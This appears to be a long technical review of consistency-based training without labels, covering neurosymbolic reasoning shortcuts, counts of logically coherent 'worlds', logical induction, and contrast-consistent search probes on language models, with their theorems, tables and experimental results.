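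Credences of 1/2 in "red is on" and 1/2 in "green is on" are coherent, since they could come from an even split between the world with only red on and the world with only green on. But the product rule multiplies them to get a 1/4 chance that both lamps are on, and penalizes them for it. This adds a reward for confidence that the designer may not have intended.

An *implicant* of a rule is a set of fixed values for some of the statements that guarantees that the rule holds, whatever the other statements are. For example, "red is off" is an implicant of the traffic light rule. Van Krieken and colleagues prove the general theorem that independent outputs give no probability to impossible assignments exactly when the outputs fixed at 0 or 1 form an implicant. Every output that is not fixed gives some probability to both true and false. Because the outputs are independent, these probabilities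 multiply, so every way of filling in the open statements has some probability. If impossible assignments have none, all of these combinations must satisfy the rule, so the fixed values form an implicant. Conversely, if the fixed values form an implicant, every combination with positive probability satisfies the rule.

For the ball, the rule is that "yellow and wooden" is true exactly when "yellow" and "wooden" are both true. Independent outputs can satisfy it in three ways: they can give "yellow" and "yellow and wooden" probability 0 and "wooden" any probability, give "wooden" and "yellow and wooden" probability 0 and "yellow" any probability, or give all three statements probability 1. The hedge is at the center of the coherent set, but under the product rule it satisfies the logical rule with a probability of only 0.625.

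The third solution, the yellow wooden ball, is disconnected from the other two. A network that has settled on either of those can reach it only by passing through credences with a higher loss, which gradient descent avoids, so the starting point matters here too. Van Krieken and colleagues show that such gaps are common.

### Does the bias come from missing counterexamples?

Faronius and Dos Martires dispute the diagnosis. They point out that van Krieken and colleagues' loss uses only examples that satisfy the rule, and call it a "truncated" version of the proper loss. The proper loss also includes examples that break the rule, with a penalty of −log(rg) when both lamps are on.

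Faronius and Dos Martires tested this with MNIST images, using a 1 for a lamp that is on and a 0 for one that is off. Two separate networks each classified one lamp, and the labels indicated only whether the pair obeyed the rule. After training on 3,200 pairs, the networks classified the individual digits almost perfectly, although none had been labelled. When Faronius and Dos Martires left out the pairs that broke the rule, the networks classified both lamps as off in every pair, even when both were on.

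The result is sound, but it does not show that independence is harmless. A second paper, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), explains why the rule-breaking pairs were so useful. Such a pair can only be two 1s, so the networks can learn from it what a 1 looks like. In a pair with one 1 and one 0, recognising the 1 then identifies the other image as a 0, so the labels together determine every digit.

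Van Krieken and colleagues then changed the rule so that the labels no longer determined the digits. In the new task, the label indicates whether two images show different digits, and the training data include both kinds of pair. A network that classifies every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all these labels right. They trained a network with independent outputs 20 times. It predicted the labels well every time, but in 11 of the 20 runs it had swapped the digits.

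Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call such a solution a *reasoning shortcut*. The model predicts the right labels from wrong beliefs about the underlying facts. Their example is a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops when it should. But if a new rule lets the car pass red lights in an emergency when no pedestrians are present, the same model may drive at people.

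In the digit task, an independent model cannot be undecided between the correct reading and the swapped one and still predict the labels. It would have to give each digit a 1/2 chance of being a 1. Each of the four combinations would then have a probability of 1/4, so the chance that the digits differ would be 1/2 for every pair, whatever its label. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that independent outputs can express every degree of preference between the remaining readings of an input only if one reading remains, or two that differ in a single statement.

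Xu and colleagues defined their loss using only the term for satisfying the rule, so van Krieken and colleagues did not remove anything from it. But Xu and colleagues added this loss to another one based on labelled data, and Faronius and Dos Martires are right that studying it alone leaves out the information in those data.

The reply helps very little for training on coherence, because facts never break a law of logic, so there are no counterexamples to collect. A photograph can show two lamps on at once, and a person can label it as breaking the rule. But if a ball is yellow and it is wooden, then "yellow and wooden" is always true of it. That leaves only the "truncated" loss. Van Krieken and colleagues' theorem applies to this loss whenever it multiplies separate outputs. The theorem does not apply to a penalty that measures the distance from the credences to the coherent set, because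 that penalty is zero for the hedge.

The two sides also disagree about how much assuming independence restricts a system. Faronius and Dos Martires argue that programming languages built on independent random choices can represent any distribution. Van Krieken and colleagues answer that this requires adding random choices to the program, which researchers seldom do when a benchmark supplies a fixed program. In November 2026, Marra and colleagues treat independence as a modelling choice and accept the negative results for systems that assume it.

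### Keeping several worlds open

A model that gives a probability to each combination can represent any split between worlds. But gradient descent on −log S still tends to concentrate the probability on one world, so the loss has to change as well.

Zombori and colleagues designed one that keeps the ratios between the acceptable answers fixed. Their *Libra-loss* is

log(1 − S) − (1/k)(log p₁ + … + log pₖ),

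where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the k acceptable answers. For a one-layer softmax network and a single example, every acceptable logit rises by the same amount, so the impossible assignments lose probability and no world gains on another. If two worlds start at 0.2 and 0.1 and are the only ones, they end at 2/3 and 1/3. This is the result of ordinary conditional probability, which rules out the impossible cases and changes nothing else. On five real datasets where each example had several candidate labels and one correct one, networks trained with this loss had the highest accuracy on three. On a set of news photographs the standard loss did better, with 64.7% against 60.4%.

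Another approach rewards uncertainty among the worlds directly. In their 2024 paper, van Krieken and colleagues added a term that rewards higher entropy to the traffic light loss. With a weight of 0.01, a model of the joint distribution spread its probability well over the three worlds. With a weight of 0.1, every run ended near an even split, whatever the starting probabilities. They expect the right weight to be very hard to find in practice. The term did not fix the model with independent outputs, which gave the impossible case a probability of about 0.02 at the higher weight.

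In 2025 they compared several models on the two digit tasks. The "even target" in the table is a loss that trains the model to give equal probability to every combination that fits the label. A joint model gives a probability to each pair of digits, while a sequential model predicts the first digit and then uses it to predict the second. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right.

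| Model and loss | Lamps: digits correct | Lamps: calibration error | Same or different: digits correct | Same or different: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard | 99.9% | 0.2% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Joint, standard | 69.3% | 29.7% | 53.6% | 45.0% |
| Joint, even target | 75.7% | 0.8% | 45.6% | 6.6% |
| Sequential, standard | 99.9% | 0.1% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Sequential, even target | 88.8% | 15.0% | 51.0% | 10.2% |

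In the "same or different" task, nothing in the training data favours the correct reading, so a method can expect to get at most about half the digits right on average. The independent model's 45% is an average over runs that got nearly every digit right and runs that got nearly every digit wrong, all with high confidence. With the even target, the confidence of the joint and sequential models reflects this ambiguity much better. But the even target also lowers the sequential model's accuracy on the lamps, where the labels do determine the digits. No method in the table does well on both tasks. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that the architecture also has to suit the problem.

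An *ensemble*, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, can represent several possible worlds even if each member settles on one. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train the members one after another. They reward each new member for predicting the labels, differing from the ensemble's average beliefs about the underlying facts, and being uncertain about those facts. Members then tend to agree only on the facts that the labels determine, so the average is confident only about those.

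BEARS, an ensemble method, was tested on a task where the labels are sums of two digits from 0 to 4, with the sums chosen so that only the digit 0 can be identified. DeepProbLog, a standard neurosymbolic system, predicted at least 90% of the sums correctly but only about 43% of the digits. BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error for the digits from 69% to 37%, and was correctly uncertain about every digit except 0. However, the calibration error for the sums rose from 2% to 9%. On dashcam images from real driving, the calibration error for objects such as pedestrians and red lights fell from 84% to 58%.

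In theory, covering every possible shortcut could require an enormous ensemble. In these experiments, 5 to 10 members were enough for a large improvement, though training time grows in proportion to their number. Disagreements among the members also show where a label would be most informative. In a task with colored shapes, Marconato and colleagues used these disagreements to choose which objects a person should label. After 50 requests, the system identified more than 90% of the shapes and colors correctly. When objects were chosen at random or by the original system's uncertainty, accuracy levelled off at about 75%.

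## Which worlds logical checks rule out and which they leave

All assignments of true and false that pass every consistency check tie for the best score, so the number of these assignments measures how much the checks leave undecided.

### Counting the survivors

Writing each of n unrelated yes-or-no questions as a statement and its negation gives 2n statements, and there are 2²ⁿ ways to assign them true or false. Negation checks require each pair to have opposite values, which leaves 2ⁿ worlds, one for every way of answering the questions. With ten questions, 1,024 of the 1,048,576 assignments remain.

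Swapping all the answers turns each of these worlds into another one. If a model replaces every credence p with 1 − p, each pair still adds up to 1 and each credence is as close to 0 or 1 as before. A model that gets everything right therefore has the same score as one that gets everything wrong. Checking that rewordings have equal credences does not help, because their credences are still equal after the swap.

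Conjunction checks can detect this swap. In the ball example, swapping the values in (1, 0, 0), the yellow plastic ball, gives (0, 1, 1), a ball that is "yellow and wooden" but not yellow. After the swap, the third statement is true whenever at least one of the first two is, so it behaves like "or" instead of "and". But the swap also turns (0, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 1), and both are consistent worlds. The check therefore catches the swap only if the ball has exactly one of the two properties.

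Conjunction checks still leave many worlds. Suppose a list contains k basic statements, which can be true or false independently, and m compound statements built from them with "and", "or" and "not". The truth values of the basic statements determine those of the compounds, so each assignment to the basic statements gives exactly one world. The full list has 2ᵏ⁺ᵐ assignments, but only 2ᵏ of them are worlds, however large m is. With ten basic statements and twenty compounds, only about one assignment in a million is a world, so random answers would almost certainly fail the checks. But a model that is wrong about a basic statement will pass if its answers about the compounds follow from its answers about the basic statements.

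Other rules leave fewer worlds. If exactly one of k options is correct, as in a multiple-choice question, there are k worlds. If each of k statements implies the next, there are k + 1, because every statement after the first true one must also be true. For example, a team that wins the football World Cup must have reached the final, and a team that reaches the final must have survived the group stage, so these three statements leave four worlds.

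Comparisons between responses are another common case. Wen and colleagues' rule is that two responses cannot each be better than the other. If we ignore ties, this still allows either response in a pair to be the better one. Five responses make ten pairs, so 1,024 worlds satisfy the rule. Requiring the choices to form a ranking reduces this to 120. The reverse of a ranking is also a ranking, so a model that puts the worst response first and the best last also passes both checks.

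| Statements and checks | Assignments | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| Ten questions with their negations | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| Ten basic statements and twenty compounds | 1,073,741,824 | 1,024 |
| Four options, exactly one correct | 16 | 4 |
| Ten statements, each implying the next | 1,024 | 11 |
| Ten comparisons that must rank five responses | 1,024 | 120 |

### Symmetries of the coherent set

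Conjunction checks rule out the global swap, but other changes still turn every world into a different one. For the ball, one such change is

(a, b, c) → (1 − a, b, b − c).

It swaps "yellow" with "not yellow" and recomputes the conjunction. The new third credence is b − c, the credence that the ball is wooden and not yellow.

The result is always coherent. The four worlds have weights of c for yellow wood, a − c for yellow plastic, b − c for red wood and 1 − a − b + c for red plastic. Substituting the new credences into these formulas swaps the weights of yellow wood and red wood, and swaps those of yellow plastic and red plastic. The weights are still nonnegative and add up to 1, so the map carries the tetrahedron onto itself.

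A similar map, (a, b, c) → (a, 1 − b, a − c), exchanges wood and plastic. These two maps, alone or together, can turn any of the four worlds into any other. Whatever ball somebody draws, a model with the correct answers could apply one of the maps and give wrong answers that are just as coherent.

The maps do not preserve distance. The worlds (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are √3 apart, but the first map sends them to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are √2 apart. A training procedure that depends on distance can therefore reach some worlds more easily than others, even though their final scores are equal.

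Some lists produce a less symmetrical coherent set. Suppose a list has three independent statements and a fourth that is true exactly when all three are true. The fourth is false in seven of the eight worlds, so those seven lie in one flat slice of the four-dimensional space. The all-true world lies outside the slice, like the tip of a pyramid. It is at the tip only because of the fourth statement. If that statement were instead true exactly when the other three were all false, the all-false world would be at the tip.

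### What all the surviving worlds agree on

A cautious model could assert only the statements that are true in every surviving world. Coherent credences are weighted averages of a statement's truth values across these worlds, so such a statement always has a credence of 1. If a statement is true in one world and false in another, mixtures of the two can give it any credence from 0 to 1. Coherence therefore fixes a statement's credence only when the statement has the same truth value in every surviving world.

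In the ball example, statements such as "if the ball is yellow and wooden, it is yellow" are true in every consistent world. For a multiple-choice question, so is the statement that one of the options is correct. The cautious model makes no mistakes, but it also gives no information about the ball or which option is correct.

Logical checks can establish more when the rules contain facts. Suppose a detective knows that either the cook or the gardener stole the silver, and that both had a key to the pantry. Two worlds remain, and in both the thief had a key. The detective can assert this without deciding who the thief was, but must first learn the two facts by some means other than logical checks.

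### Checking only some of the rules

Checking full coherence can be very hard, so a developer may check only small groups of statements, and some impossible answers may then pass. For example, if the checks on the ball require only that c be no greater than either a or b, a model can answer (1, 1, 0) and receive no penalty for incoherence or lack of confidence.

A more surprising failure comes from a story by the mathematician Ernst Specker, which Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman retell in *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (2010). A seer asks each of his daughter's suitors to predict which of three closed boxes contain a gem. Every prediction must mark at least two boxes as both full or both empty. The seer tells the suitor to open two such boxes, and one is always full and the other empty. *Contextuality beyond the Kochen-Specker theorem* (2016) describes a probabilistic version,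 in which a fair coin decides which of any two opened boxes has the gem.

Suppose a model gives each of three boxes a 1/2 chance of being full and is certain that any two of them differ. Its answers pass every check on a pair of boxes. For the first two boxes, for example, its answers fit an even mixture of "full, empty" and "empty, full". But no world fits all three certainties, because at least two of the three boxes must have the same contents. In any world, either two of the three pairs differ or none do, so coherent credences in the three differences add up to at most 2, while the model's add up to 3.

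Rewarding confidence does not fix this. The credences in the three statements about boxes and the three about differences are, in that order, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1, 1). If two boxes have credences x and y, the checks on that pair limit the credence that they differ to at most 1 − |x + y − 1|. With a confidence penalty of p(1 − p) for each statement, the total penalty is 3/4.

Raising the first box's credence by a small amount ε reduces its own penalty by ε². But the model must also lower its credence in two of the differences by at least ε each, which adds about 2ε to the penalty. Every other small change that passes the checks also increases the total penalty. If training takes small steps that pass these checks, it will stay at this point, even though the answers are incoherent and match no world. A check on all three boxes together would rule the point out.

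Liang and colleagues mention that a hidden mechanism could trivially produce the seer's results by moving the gems once it is known which boxes the suitor will open. A language model could do something similar if a developer asked about each pair in a separate conversation, because its answer about the first box could depend on which other box was in the prompt. If the developer instead collected one yes-or-no answer per box and used those answers in every check, at least one pair would fail.

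### Statements that mathematics decides

In mathematics, consistency alone can sometimes determine the truth. The equation 17 × 23 = 391 is true in every world that obeys the rules of arithmetic, so a full set of checks would rule out every other answer without labels. But those checks would amount to doing the multiplication. If the only check is that two different answers cannot both be correct, a model can confidently answer 401 and pass.

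Harder statements may need far more checking. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) models this with a process that lists more theorems each day. On day n, for example, it might list every statement provable from the standard axioms of arithmetic in at most n characters. The surviving worlds on that day are the truth assignments consistent with the listed theorems under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A statement with a very long proof can remain true in some surviving worlds and false in others for a long time. No program can work out, for every statement, whether the process will ever settle it.

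The axioms neither prove nor refute certain statements. Gödel showed that, if the axioms of arithmetic are true, the statement that they are consistent is one of these. Even unlimited checking against the axioms therefore leaves some worlds where such a statement is true and others where it is false.

De Finetti's betting argument is too demanding here, because an opponent who knows one theorem that the person has not yet proved can arrange a sure loss. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only *traders* whose computation time grows no faster than some power of the number of days. A trader exploits a set of prices if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit, judged by the worlds not yet ruled out each day. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of credences that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can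 produce one.

Its credences converge to a coherent mixture of the worlds that fit the axioms. Provable statements approach a credence of 1 and refutable statements approach 0, but undecidable ones end up strictly in between. To see why, suppose a trader starts with $1 and buys a share in an undecidable statement when its price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. The trader can never lose more than $1, but if the price fell toward 0, the possible gains would have no limit, because the statement is true in some world that fits the axioms, and each share is worth $1 there.

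A logical inductor also learns relationships between statements before it learns which ones are true. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a sequence of groups of seven statements, with exactly three true in each group. Of the 128 ways to label a group's statements true or false, 35 fit this rule. The inductor learns to give the seven statements credences that add up to about 3, even when it cannot determine which three are true. If no available method can predict a very distant digit of π, the inductor learns to give a credence of about 10% to the claim that the digit is a 7.

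A confidence reward would push these credences toward 0 or 1 before any proof settled the question. It would do the same to credences in undecidable statements, which no proof from the axioms can settle.

Logical induction is a theoretical standard, not a practical training method. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm does not run efficiently. Its guarantees also concern the long run, so a logical inductor's credences could all be nonsense on the 23rd day and the sequence would still meet the definition.

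### Counting the ways a network can misread its inputs

Researchers have also counted the surviving solutions for neural networks that read facts from an input and use a fixed rule to turn them into a label. The count includes reasoning shortcuts, such as the swapped digits in van Krieken and colleagues' experiment.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a formula for the number of solutions. Let g be the true combination of facts in an input, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the rule that turns facts into a label. The solutions are all the maps α for which

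β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every g in the training data. One of them reports the facts correctly, and the rest are shortcuts. If the training data include every combination and the network can learn any map, it can report each combination as any other with the same label. The number of solutions is then the product, over all labels, of Nᴺ, where N is the number of combinations with that label.

Their example, the *XOR* task, uses three bits, each 0 or 1, and a label for whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Four of the eight combinations are odd and four are even, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴, or 65,536, solutions. Adding more data does not reduce this number, because the data already include every combination.

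The formula also applies to the ball. Suppose a network sees photographs of all four kinds of ball and must report whether each ball is yellow, whether it is wooden, and whether it is both. If training checks only that the report is logically possible, the network can report each kind of ball as any of the four, which gives 4⁴, or 256, solutions. Every photograph here has the same label, "consistent", whereas the XOR network learns from odd and even labels.

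We can reduce the number of solutions by requiring the network to give a different report for each combination. Training can encourage this by having a second network reconstruct the input from the reported facts, which is impossible if two different inputs produce the same report. For the ball, this requirement leaves 24 solutions, one for each way of rearranging the four corners of the tetrahedron. If we also use separate networks for color and material, only four remain, because each network either reports its property correctly or always reports the opposite.

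Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) calculate in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* that redrawing leaves 4! × 4! = 576 solutions to the three-bit task. The table compares redrawing with other remedies, including labelling the bits themselves.

| Remedy in the three-bit task | Solutions left |
|---|---|
| None | 65,536 |
| Correct bits supplied for one odd and one even combination | 4,096 |
| Redrawing the input | 576 |
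| Redrawing, with the same two combinations labelled | 36 |
| One network that reads every bit separately | 1 |

Using the same network for every bit rules out the reversal because reversing all three bits changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which contradicts the label. With two bits, this becomes van Krieken and colleagues' "same or different" task. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues count 16 solutions to the two-bit task for an unrestricted network. A single network that reads each bit separately still has two, the correct one and the reversal. If each of three bits has its own network, reversing any two preserves the label, so four solutions remain.

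Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested this remedy on three systems, DeepProbLog, logic tensor networks (which allow statements to be partly true), and a version of the semantic loss. For each system, they collected 30 training runs that fit the labels almost perfectly. On the three-bit task, every run had learned a shortcut. On a task with sums of two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% of runs had, even though the data included every pair of digits. When one network read each bit or digit separately, no run on either task learned a shortcut.

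That restriction is not enough when the data leave out some combinations. In one of Marconato and colleagues' datasets, the sums of even digits are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A network that reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 gets all four sums right. They count seven possible readings of the even digits, but solving the equations directly gives six. The odd digits have the same structure and also allow six, so there are 36 possible readings of all ten digits.

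Labels for the digits 4 and 9 would reduce this to one solution. But DeepProbLog trained with these labels still had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, at most 100%) of only 0.1% for recognizing the digits. The score reached 96.2% when training also used redrawing and a term that encouraged the network to use all the digits. The formula counts the solutions with the best possible score, but training may fail to find the right one even when it is the only one left.

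Training a network to predict different labels for the same inputs can also remove shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on the digit pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A network trained only on the sums can read 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 and still get every sum right. One trained only on the products can swap 1 and 3 and read 2 as anything. Only the correct reading gives both the right sums and the right products. All three systems scored at least 98% on recognizing the digits when trained to predict both, compared with about 0% when trained on sums alone.

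Larger tasks can have enormous numbers of shortcuts. For a driving dataset, Marconato and colleagues calculate that the rules for moving forward and stopping allow 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ solutions, or about 10⁶⁹¹, if a network can learn any map. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) includes a program that counts a task's shortcuts before anyone trains a network on it.

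## Contrast-consistent search and the features it finds

Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search (CCS) was the first large test on language models of rewarding consistency and confidence together. It checks consistency only between a statement and its negation, which leaves 2ⁿ possible worlds for n questions. Even so, Burns and colleagues found in 2022 that it often picked out the right answers. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues proved that its loss does not favour right answers over wrong ones, and they made CCS track an irrelevant word by adding that word to the prompts. Both studies used language models from 2022 or earlier, but the proofs do not depend on the model.

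### How the method works

CCS leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe on its activations. For each question, it builds a *contrast pair*, two texts that give opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other is false. CCS runs the model on both and records the activations at the last word of each, which gives two lists of d numbers, φ⁺ for the "Yes" text and φ⁻ for the "No" text.

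The most obvious difference between the two lists is that the texts in one end in "Yes" and the texts in the other end in "No". A probe that only detected the last word would call every "Yes" text true and every "No" text false, which is consistent and confident. To prevent this, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation across all questions from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for the "No" activations. After this *normalisation*, each group has an average of zero.

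The probe then gives each text a probability of being true,

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b),

where θ is a list of d weights, b is a single number, and the sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the two texts in a pair, the loss for that question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

These terms are the penalties for inconsistency and for lack of confidence described earlier. The table shows how they score several pairs of probabilities.

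| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows the best a probe can do if it gives every text the same probability. After training, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and answers "yes" if the result is above 1/2.

### Accuracy on ten datasets

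Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and questions about a passage. They compared CCS with *zero-shot prompting*, which asks the model the question without examples and takes the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, zero-shot prompting was right 62.8% of the time. Adjusting the threshold so that each answer came up equally often raised this to 67.2%. CCS reached 71.2%, and a probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%.

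CCS improved on adjusted prompting by almost 13 percentage points for T5 but was about 2 points worse for RoBERTa. It was less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and a probe trained on one dataset often worked on others with quite different questions. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that the models have a general representation of truth.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. For UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, accuracy under prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82%. This suggests that a probe can find correct answers that the model does not output. However, they found that correctly answered questions in the same position had a similar effect, so the model may have been reacting to an unusual prompt rather than imitating the errors.

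The evaluation used some information about the right answers. The loss does not determine the orientation of the probe, so Burns and colleagues used whichever orientation was more accurate on the test questions. They also balanced the datasets so that both answers were correct equally often. According to *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, CCS can fail without this balance. Normalisation may be one reason. If "Yes" is the right answer to every question, subtracting the averages removes the typical difference between true and false texts along with the difference between "Yes" and "No".

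### Any yes-or-no feature gets a perfect score

Burns and colleagues designed CCS on the assumption that few features in a language model behave like truth under negation. Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem shows that the loss cannot tell truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h be a rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. It could be the correct answer, whether the question contains the letter z, or the result of a coin toss. Define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss on each question is

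[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

The first term vanishes because the two copies of h cancel, and the second because either h or 1 − h is 0. The averaged prediction is [h + 1 − (1 − h)]/2, which is h. The probe therefore answers every question as h does and has the lowest possible loss. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only come arbitrarily close to that loss.

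Each choice of h is a world that negation checks allow, so the theorem is the general result about coherence and confidence applied to this loss.

The second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. Any probe can be changed to give any set of yes-or-no answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe disagrees with those answers, p⁺ becomes 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ becomes 1 − p⁻.

This requires a small correction to the confidence term, which originally rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Suppose p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2. Reversing them, by subtracting each from 1, gives 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is 0.01 both times, but the original confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues instead square the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. That smallest value is 0.1 both before and after the reversal.

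Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe, or even that such a probe can be linear, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. This matters because Burns and colleagues' assumption was about features that a language model represents, not every rule someone could write down.

### How many answers a linear probe can give

A theorem Thomas Cover proved in 1965 shows how flexible a linear probe is. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that the probe's answer depends only on the difference u = φ⁺ − φ⁻. The averaged prediction is above 1/2 when p⁺ is greater than p⁻, and because the bias b cancels, this happens exactly when θ · u is positive. Each question is therefore a point u in d-dimensional space, and the probe answers "yes" on one side of a flat surface through the origin.

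Call a way of answering all N questions a *labelling*. Cover's theorem, as *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states it, is that such surfaces can produce

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

labellings, where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1. The points must be in *general position*, which means that no point in any group of d or fewer is a weighted sum of the others. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this a rather weak condition. Points drawn independently from a bell curve, for example, satisfy it with probability 1.

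*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the proof, which adds one point at a time. Every labelling of the first N points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a surface that produces it can pass through the new point, because tilting the surface slightly then puts the point on either side. Surfaces that must pass through the new point have one less dimension to vary in. Writing L(N, d) for the number of labellings, we get

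L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1).

This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and starting from L(1, d) = 2 it gives Cover's sum.

If N ≤ d, the sum includes every term C(N−1, k), so it equals 2ᴺ⁻¹. The total is then 2ᴺ, so the probe can produce every possible labelling. If N = 2d, it can produce exactly half of them. When the points are not in general position, the probe can produce fewer labellings, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes.

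Normalisation makes the differences add up to zero, so the points are not quite in general position. The points cannot all lie on the same side of the surface, so the probe cannot answer "yes" to every question or "no" to every question. If N is at most d + 1 and the points have no other linear dependence, Cover's formula with N − 1 dimensions gives 2ᴺ − 2 possible labellings, which is all of them except those two.

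Most of Burns and colleagues' datasets had 600 training questions. Each activation vector had 1,024 numbers for UnifiedQA and 4,096 for GPT-J, according to Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023). So with one prompt per question, a linear probe on either model could give almost any set of answers to the 600 questions.

Getting a low loss is harder than giving the chosen answers, because p⁺ and p⁻ must also be close to 0 and 1. The probe then has to place 2N activations correctly instead of N differences. After normalisation, these activations span at most 2N − 2 dimensions. If d is at least that large and the activations have no further linear relationships, some θ gives every activation the required sign, unless the answers are all "yes" or all "no". Multiplying θ by a large enough number then brings the loss as close to zero as we like. For 600 questions,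 this requires 1,198 dimensions, and GPT-J has 4,096. For UnifiedQA, the result is guaranteed only up to 513 questions.

Burns and colleagues usually used about nine prompts per question, giving about 5,400 pairs, so the guarantee does not cover their main results. More data restricts the probe, but many labellings remain possible. With 10,000 points in general position in 1,024 dimensions, a probe can still produce more than 2⁴⁷⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ labellings.

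Roger found signs of this freedom in practice. On new questions, a trained probe's loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss it would get by giving every text a probability of 0.4. The probe often gave both texts in a pair a high probability, or both a low one. Its answers were still mostly right, because it tended to give the correct text the higher probability. Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss, and that one can always train on the questions of interest, because the method needs no labels.

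### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinions

Cover's count shows what a probe could learn, and Farquhar and colleagues tested what it does learn in experiments on T5-11B, an instruction-trained version called T5-FLAN-XXL, and Chinchilla-70B. They compared CCS with two standard ways of finding groups in unlabelled data. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences u vary most and splits the questions by whether their values along it are above or below zero. *K-means* sorts the questions into two clusters, each around its own average. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which for CCS changed only the probe's starting parameters.

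The task in the first experiment was to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, all three methods then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels could still classify the reviews, so the relevant information was still present.

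The added words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL. When the task was to identify the topic of a passage, PCA and k-means on Chinchilla still found the topic, while CCS found the topic with some seeds and the added word with others. The dependence on starting values described earlier therefore also occurs in a real language model.

A real dataset is unlikely to contain such odd endings, so the second experiment used a character's opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. On Chinchilla, the methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. This effect appeared with one mention of the opinion on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but took about five on T5-FLAN-XXL.

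The probes may have found a representation of Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that a simpler explanation fits equally well. Each text contains Alice's verdict and the proposed answer, and the probe may only detect whether those two words match. They match in exactly one text of each pair, so a probe that detects matches is perfectly consistent. Under both explanations, the probe has not learned to judge the review.

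In the third experiment, the prompts began with examples of Alice's answers but never stated her opinion on the question being asked. The passages came from DBpedia, which has 14 topics, and half of the passages were about companies. Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave wrong answers in the examples whenever the topic was a company. On Chinchilla, nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but were accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means were accurate on all topics, as were all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL. This is the weakest of the three results, and Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce it on three other models.

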